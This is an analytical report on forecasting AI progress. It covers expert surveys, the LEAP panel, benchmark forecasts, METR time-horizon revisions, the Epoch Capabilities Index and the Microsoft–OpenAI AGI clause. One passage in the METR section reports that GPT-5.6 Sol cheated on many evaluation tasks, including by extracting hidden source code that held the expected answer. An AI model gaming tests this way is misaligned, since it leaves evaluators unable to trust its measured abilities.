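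AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to questions, and the groups were too large for chance differences between them to produce a gap of 69 years. This rules out the simplest explanation, that pessimists about automation happened to answer about occupations, so something in the questions caused the gap.

The two sets of questions differed in several ways at once, so random assignment does not show which difference affected the answers. Grace and colleagues list the possible causes and say they do not know which is responsible.

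Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those asked about occupations could allow for wars and pandemics. A rough calculation suggests that this difference cannot explain much of the gap between the forecasts. A straight line between the two HLMI figures gives about a 30% chance by 2037, whereas respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by that year. If the two milestones are really the same event, and disruption accounts for the whole gap, respondents must have thought major disruption at least 67% likely within 14 years, which hardly anyone forecasts.

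The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. All occupations become automatable only when the last one does, and these respondents had just been thinking about which occupations would be last. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt, and may have pictured an ordinary task or their own work.

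Respondents may also have read the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them. Some may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work. Others may have forecast when employers will have replaced everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. That is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording explicitly excludes deployment. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected AI that could do everything better than people to go unused for several generations. If many respondents were forecasting adoption, they did expect roughly that.

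AI Impacts could separate some of these causes in a future survey by varying one thing at a time. It could ask about tasks or occupations, with or without the assumption of undisrupted science, and with or without the warm-up questions, for a total of eight versions. Divided evenly, the 2,488 answers from 2023 would have given each version about 310, more than the roughly 250 that AI Impacts collected for each of its narrower tasks.

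Even then, the experiment would show only what changes people's answers, not which version yields the better forecast. The comparison of the two answer formats has the same limit, though it is a much cleaner test because both formats used the same definition of HLMI. People given fixed probabilities put the 50% date 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight in producing the well-known forecast of 2047.

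Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations. His combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions are about the same event. If respondents had different events in mind, such as the software becoming feasible and workers actually being replaced on a large scale, the forecast averages the probabilities of different things and is hard to use for any decision.

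### What identical wording protects

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which went out in December 2024 but appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives its main dates. The series now looks like this:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
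|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio reports that the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18 between surveys taken eight years apart. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys. The other 19 come from respondents forecasting an earlier calendar date.

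The main strength of the AI Impacts series is that its questions have stayed almost identical across surveys. If a question's wording makes everyone's answer ten years too late, it does so in each survey, and the error cancels out when one survey's date is subtracted from another's. A reader can therefore doubt that HLMI will arrive in 2042 and still believe that researchers expect it sooner than they used to.

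Subtracting one date from another removes the error only if the error is a fixed number of years, and the table suggests that it is not. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the full-automation date 66 years earlier. But the expected waits both roughly halved, from 38 years to 18 for HLMI and from 142 years to 74 for full automation. In all three surveys, full automation was about four times as far away as HLMI. The wording seems to multiply the wait, so "the expected wait halved" is a safer summary of the trend than any number of years.

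Survey results can change because different people answer, even when the questions stay the same. In 2023 AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six, though Grace and colleagues found that this had little effect on opinion. In the 2024 survey, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Some biases make the forecast date later, not earlier as critics usually suspect. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply in 2023, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so a fully representative sample would probably have given an earlier date.

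The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same. In 2016 a researcher reading about "human workers" would have pictured people working without AI. By December 2024 many programmers worked with an AI assistant all day, and a machine must be considerably better to beat a programmer with an assistant than one without. Respondents who made that comparison faced a harder milestone than earlier respondents. "Task" may have come to mean the short, self-contained problems on which companies test their models, which would make the milestone easier. AI Impacts could check for such changes by asking a random subset of respondents which workers and tasks they had in mind.

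Because of the delay in publication, most people read the 2042 date almost two years after researchers gave it, so it doesn't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

### A definition that depends on future agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel known as LEAP. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project.

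In April and May 2026 the Institute asked about AGI, using a demanding definition that requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

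These years are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%). She would reach 50% later than 2050, in the year by which her conditional forecast gives a 62.5% chance of agreement (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). The superforecasters' 2047 matches the HLMI date from the 2023 survey, but this is a coincidence, because the two forecasts define the event differently. HLMI includes physical tasks, requires machines to be cheaper than people and assumes that science continues undisrupted. The Institute's AGI leaves out physical work, sets the threshold at the 90th percentile and depends on a panel's judgment.

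That last condition changes what a forecast has to cover. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will meet the definition by 2045. She thinks that if it does, most panelists will acknowledge it with a probability of 70%, and that if it does not, there is a 10% chance they will declare AGI anyway. Her forecast is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%.

Suppose companies and newspapers begin to call every new system AGI, and she raises the 10% to 30% because she expects panelists to pick up the habit. Her forecast rises to 54%, although her view of the technology has not changed. She is right to count the looser usage because the event depends partly on how the panel will use the word, so news about that usage is ordinary evidence. She could rightly ignore it if the event were purely technical. Usage could also become stricter, because panelists who work beside very capable systems for years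 may demand more before they call a system "better than a professional", just as many people narrowed their idea of thinking after Deep Blue won.

A panel's judgement does not depend on a discontinued contest, as the weak Metaculus question does, and panelists can weigh abilities that nobody thought to list. But a panel planned for three years cannot report what its members think in 2050. Someone would have to convene a successor, and its membership would affect the result.

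A small poll from October 2026 illustrates how far researchers are from agreement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Under this looser definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, a further 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. A poll of 103 volunteers is weak evidence about the profession, but it shows that whether a threshold of "most panelists" is met could depend on how a few people read a definition.

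Questions about a panel's later judgement can also confuse the people who analyse the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after forum readers found an error involving a question of this kind. If every panelist expects 30% of the panel to conclude in 2030 that progress was rapid, it doesn't follow that any of them gives rapid progress a 30% probability. Each might be nearly certain that progress will be moderate, and also certain that 30% of the panel will call it rapid.

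### How well earlier forecasts did

Forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored for decades, but some shorter-term forecasts already can be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, had collected them about a year earlier, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Of the participants, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

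That last figure can be compared with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which used the same definition of HLMI at about the same time. One group had a median of 2030, while the other had a combined 50% date of 2042. The two statistics are calculated differently, but most of the difference probably comes from who was asked.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
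|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
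| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Forecasters were too low on Cybench, partly because some of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous abilities. Their largest error was on revenue. The survey had given them an old starting figure for OpenAI, but their forecasts would still have been too low with a current one. Annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even the threefold growth that the more optimistic participants expected would have raised it only to $19.2 billion.

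AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The last increase is consistent with a 30% forecast, since events with that probability happen often. Participants also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating, but this forecast could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

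Todd's comparison of forecasts with recent progress included his own, some of which he made as a member of LEAP. In August 2025 he predicted a best score on FrontierMath of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, for the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast, but AI systems had scored 53% a year before the deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

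Among the groups whose forecasts Todd found too slow, superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks that expecting what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have worked well. That correction fits short-range promises and is loose, since it allows an event to take up to three times as long as announced. It gives no reason to adjust a leader's date for AGI in the same way.

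The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The 2023 estimate was 27 years, which implies 2050, so researchers had moved this date later while moving HLMI earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it by 2040, which is an easier standard to meet. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

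Todd's overall verdict is probably right, though the timing of his scoring favours it slightly. Unless someone revises a benchmark, its best score can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low in April but cannot prove too high until December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, for instance, may yet turn out to be an overestimate. This timing effect is too small to explain scores that arrive years ahead of schedule. However, the misses are not independent, because a single improvement in general ability tends to raise scores on many benchmarks together, so ten forecasts that were all too low may reflect one mistake.

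Some cautious forecasts were accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, and it has not.

### When a missed benchmark should move a milestone date

A forecaster who badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath can use Bayes' rule to decide whether to bring forward her date for HLMI. Suppose she gave a 30% chance of HLMI by 2035. She also thought a FrontierMath score above 90% by autumn 2026 had a 20% chance if HLMI was coming by 2035 and a 5% chance otherwise. A score that high multiplies her odds by four, from 3:7 to 12:7, so she should raise her probability to about 63%.

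Another forecaster starts from the same 30% but has always expected benchmark scores to run far ahead of practical ability. She gave the score a 20% chance if HLMI was near and a 16% chance if it was not. The result therefore raises her odds by a quarter and her forecast to about 35%. Both women thought the result was unlikely, but it should change the first woman's forecast a great deal and the second's very little.

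Why a forecast missed matters more than by how much. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. Anyone who made the same halfway assumption when predicting the date of a milestone should correct that date too.

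His other mistake was not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and adds two points for each later period expects 10% after three more, while one who doubles it each period expects 32%. Correcting this mistake should change forecasts of other benchmarks with low scores, but it should not change a forecast date for HLMI unless that date was based on the same error. Similarly, forecasters who missed on Cybench because they expected companies to keep quiet about their results learned about companies' publicity, which has no bearing on HLMI.

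The mathematics results are more informative because they bear on the connection between benchmarks and real work. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If OpenAI's results hold up, the gap was small, at least in mathematics. A forecaster who predicted a late arrival of HLMI because she expected the same gap would then have less reason to do so. She could still point out that proofs are unusually easy to check and that most jobs have no such clear test of success.

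People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much a high score reveals about the distance left to AGI, so both could predict next year's score correctly without settling the disagreement. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI system a clean problem with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel.

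The AI Digest forecasts show the same thing on a larger scale. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer one group's timelines. The test was also narrow, because 90% of the participants expected HLMI by 2040 and hardly any thought it was a lifetime away. In Todd's scoring, the superforecasters predicted slower near-term progress than the experts, yet on the LEAP panel they gave a slightly earlier date for AGI.

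Evidence from outside the benchmarks could better distinguish between the two camps' views, but so far it is mixed. Revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, which suggests that customers find the systems useful, while GDP and employment are close to what the cautious forecasters predicted. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters state in advance which observations would make them reconsider. They suggest two that would undermine the assumptions behind long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Forecasters can check the first fairly directly, but for the second they need to define "substantial" before anyone sees the figures.

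## Time horizons and capability indices

To check whether AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, forecasters need a measure of how long a task a system can handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of the results is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses the measure in its forecasting model. But METR changed its method more than once in 2026, so a forecast of "ten hours" can refer to different events depending on when it was made.

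### From human task times to a single number

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates time horizons using about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

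METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, usually gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four. If METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time instead, which is common for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

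An AI system then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Because success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

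The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for the best public systems of early 2026: about 12 hours at 50% and about 1.5 hours at 80%. These match a β of two-thirds. For a 1.5-hour task, t/h is 1/8 and (1/8)^(2/3) is 1/4, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. The same curve gives a 20% chance of success on a 96-hour task, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to test that part of the curve.

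People often misread time horizons. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the AI works, as one of the measure's main authors stressed in a note for METR (2026) on its limitations. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also those of a newcomer to the project, and an experienced employee might need much less. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon length, rather than being even on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

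### Corrections and changes of quantity

In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised the description or human completion time of 53 others and moved to different testing software. Some of these changes were corrections, because many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. But METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite.

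The testing software seems to have mattered less than the change of tasks. When METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, its time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270. On the new tasks, it rose to 320.

The change of suite also made progress look faster. The horizon of the leading models since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old suite, but it doubled every 131 days on the new one. If a forecaster extends the trend from Opus 4.5 to tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, the old figures give a wait of about 27 months (5.05 doublings) and the new ones about 21 months (4.91 doublings). Her date moves six months earlier although no new model has appeared. Moving it may still be right, because the extra long tasks measure strong models more precisely, and a better measurement is evidence. But she should say that the new date also refers to a slightly different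 set of tasks.

The revision of 3 March corrected METR's fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so most of its results lie on the upper part of the curve, and a flatter curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, though METR was still estimating the same quantity from the same attempts.

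Even a pure correction can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. A question about whether METR's chart would show a horizon above 13 hours by the end of that month should resolve as yes, because the chart did. But if the question was about the model's actual horizon and named METR's best estimate as the evidence, an administrator should use the corrected figure and resolve it as no.

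More revisions of this kind are possible. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tested other reasonable ways to analyse the data. When it counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which lengthened the horizon. Leaving out tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about seven hours. Most variations gave lower figures, but they stayed within the very wide confidence interval. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

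In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

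The three numbers measure different things. The standard method measures how long a task the model completes without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how long a task it can get marked correct by any means. Discarding the attempts where it cheated gives its success rate when it does not cheat, but here that left no results for several of the most informative long tasks. Only the 11.3-hour figure follows the rule METR had applied to earlier models, so it is the one to use if a question specifies the standard method. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

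METR considered none of the three figures robust. Its policy is to chart only numbers it is confident in, and as of 13 August the chart's last logged update was on 8 May. GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore not count in a question that relies on the chart. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and a forecaster can do the same.

By then the suite was also running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) already called it nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some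 more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A working week is longer than any task in the January suite, so METR could measure a week-long horizon only by changing the suite again. Anyone with an open forecast from early 2026 needs to know how the new tasks change the horizons of models that the January suite measured well. Open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations, would matter even more if it counted towards the horizon. When METR had AI systems do this, its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

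### Converting a ten-hour forecast

Forecasters can convert an old forecast to the new scale using models that METR measured on both suites. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one, a factor of about 1.11, so a forecast of ten hours on the old suite becomes about 11 hours on the new one. The other models in METR's comparison give very different results.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Factor | Ten hours becomes |
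|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 6.5 hours |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 | 4.2 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 | 10.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 | 11.7 hours |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 | 12.9 hours |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 | 15.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 | 11.1 hours |

The new suite lowered the estimates for weak models and raised those for strong ones, so a single multiplier cannot reproduce the change. The geometric mean of the seven factors, 0.96, is therefore misleading, and applying it would leave the forecast almost unchanged.

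A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all seven pairs allows for stretching, and it converts ten hours to about 18. But it would have put Opus 4.5 at about 440 minutes instead of 320, and the two old GPT-4 models largely determine its slope. The average factor for the five models from 2025 is 1.23, which converts ten hours to about 12.

Opus 4.5 is the best single guide because it is closest to the forecast, though even its horizon was less than five hours on the old suite. Some of the difference between the factors is probably noise, since the old confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

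A forecaster can include this uncertainty in her forecast. Suppose she is forecasting whether any model will reach ten hours on the new suite by some date. Ten hours on the new suite corresponds to nine on the old one if the factor is 1.11, and to about six and a half if it is 1.55. She had given a 45% chance of at least nine hours on the old suite and a 60% chance of at least six and a half. If she thinks the two factors are equally likely, her new forecast is the average, 52.5%.

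The January figures also contain the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's estimate from 14.5 hours to 12, a factor of about 0.83. The same factor would reduce the converted 11 hours to about nine. The two revisions roughly cancel out for a forecast in this range, but they would not for a model at GPT-4's level, because the new tasks had already lowered its estimate.

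### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

METR's chart depends on one suite of tasks, and strong models eventually pass nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks instead. It adapts a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

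score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores. Adding ten points to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on one scale if another model links their tests. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 130, and A and a harder benchmark, B, both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 73% on A, which implies an ability of 140, and 38% on B, which implies that B has a difficulty of 145. Model Y has taken only B and scores 62%, so its ability is 150. Because X took both benchmarks, Y can be compared with models that have taken only A.

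Now another model that scored 73% on A takes B and gets 48%. On its own, this result would put B's difficulty at about 141. The new fit puts it at 143, roughly midway between 141 and 145, so Y's ability drops to about 148 even though its score on B hasn't changed. Past values shift whenever Epoch AI adds models, adds benchmarks or corrects old scores. The shifts are often small. For example, Epoch AI listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its table and at 142.7 in a later one.

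Anyone forecasting that a model will reach 170 should therefore specify which edition of the index counts. It is safer to forecast whether a model will score at least 20 points above GPT-5 in the edition current at the deadline. Comparing models within one edition removes errors that shift every score by the same amount, but not errors that stretch the gaps between scores.

It also matters whose index a forecast refers to, because OpenAI and Anthropic each track progress with their own version. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figure as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the indices and the periods both differ, the gap does not by itself show that progress has accelerated.

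The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, among models with both measurements. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's latest trend.

Naam argues mainly that neither scale describes real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI to calculate that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Estimates converted from the index were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, and a company's own experts are faster, perhaps by as much as ten times. The rest may come from vague instructions and work that is hard to check.

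This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office, though Naam allows that it does not show METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The company data can also drift as the mix of tasks changes. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. If they handed over harder work, the success rate understates the progress.

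In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Replacement, correction and retirement

The individual benchmarks behind forecasts also change, and how an open question should be resolved depends on the kind of change. The ARC Prize Foundation has replaced its test of abstract reasoning with harder versions. In the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver infers a rule from examples on coloured grids, and by 2026 the best systems scored about 98%. In March 2026 the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. People could solve all of them, while the best AI scored 0.5%.

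The score is low because ARC-AGI-3 is a different and harder test, not because AI systems had become less able. A forecast about ARC-AGI-1 should resolve on ARC-AGI-1, which still exists unchanged, and ARC-AGI-3 needs its own question. If a question refers only to "ARC-AGI", an administrator should use the version current when the question opened.

Specifying the version may not be enough to resolve a question. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A forecast of "above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore false with the first harness but true with the second. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like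 figure, so questions meant to compare models should use it. The higher score suits questions about the best result a company can get from its model with its own tools.

In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a second version of FrontierMath, which kept the same name and purpose but dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on it. A question about how much of this mathematics AI can solve should normally use the corrected version, because matching a wrong answer key is not what forecasters meant to predict. A question about the score on the original files should still use those files.

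Some thresholds give the same answer on either set of problems. A score of 97.6% is about 42 of the 43 problems. If all 43 come from the original 50, the system would solve between 42 and 49 of the original set, or 84% to 98%, depending on the other seven. A question with a threshold of 80% can therefore resolve as yes. With a threshold of 90%, someone needs to mark the seven missing problems, or the question needs a rule about corrections.

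The correction also affects how to judge earlier forecasts. Before it was made, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32%, which he compared with a later score of 94%. Even if the AI had been marked wrong on every faulty problem in the old version, it would still have scored roughly 50%. Todd therefore underestimated progress, but perhaps by less than the gap between 32% and 94% suggests.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding problems, lost credibility, and no replacement was agreed on. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

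If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score only about 84%. The AI Digest forecasters predicted 88%, which proved too high. They seemed too optimistic about programming, but part of their error may have been about the test.

A retired benchmark can still settle a forecast if someone publishes a score under the original conditions before the deadline. That score should count for the question as written, even though training on the problems makes it weak evidence of ability. Scores from a newer programming test should not count, because no one forecast them. If developers stop running the benchmark and no valid score appears, the administrator should annul the question, because a missing score does not show that the systems would have failed. The exception is a question whose wording made publication part of what was being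 forecast.

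## Company milestones: the AGI clause and "powerful AI"

For almost seven years, valuable rights in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies therefore had more at stake than a forecasting site, which can annul a question with little loss when a benchmark breaks down. They tried several ways of deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, then replaced that condition with fixed dates. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, published a forecast of "powerful AI" in March 2025 that gave a date but no test for whether it had come true, so an outside researcher wrote one.

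### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the AGI clause through the companies' public statements from then on. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter.

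Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms therefore excluded AGI, potentially the most valuable thing OpenAI would ever build. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement, would decide when a system qualified as AGI. This suited OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, but it also let OpenAI decide when its own obligations ended. The definition did little to limit that power, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wages employers pay, and AI might reach those thresholds years apart.

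A 2023 agreement set a more objective test based on profit. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, so this account is based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

Profit is much easier to audit than general intelligence, and the threshold protected Microsoft from an early exit by OpenAI. But it doesn't measure general intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from excellent but narrow software, or lose money on a system that outperforms people at most work. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so someone might still have had to estimate future earnings.

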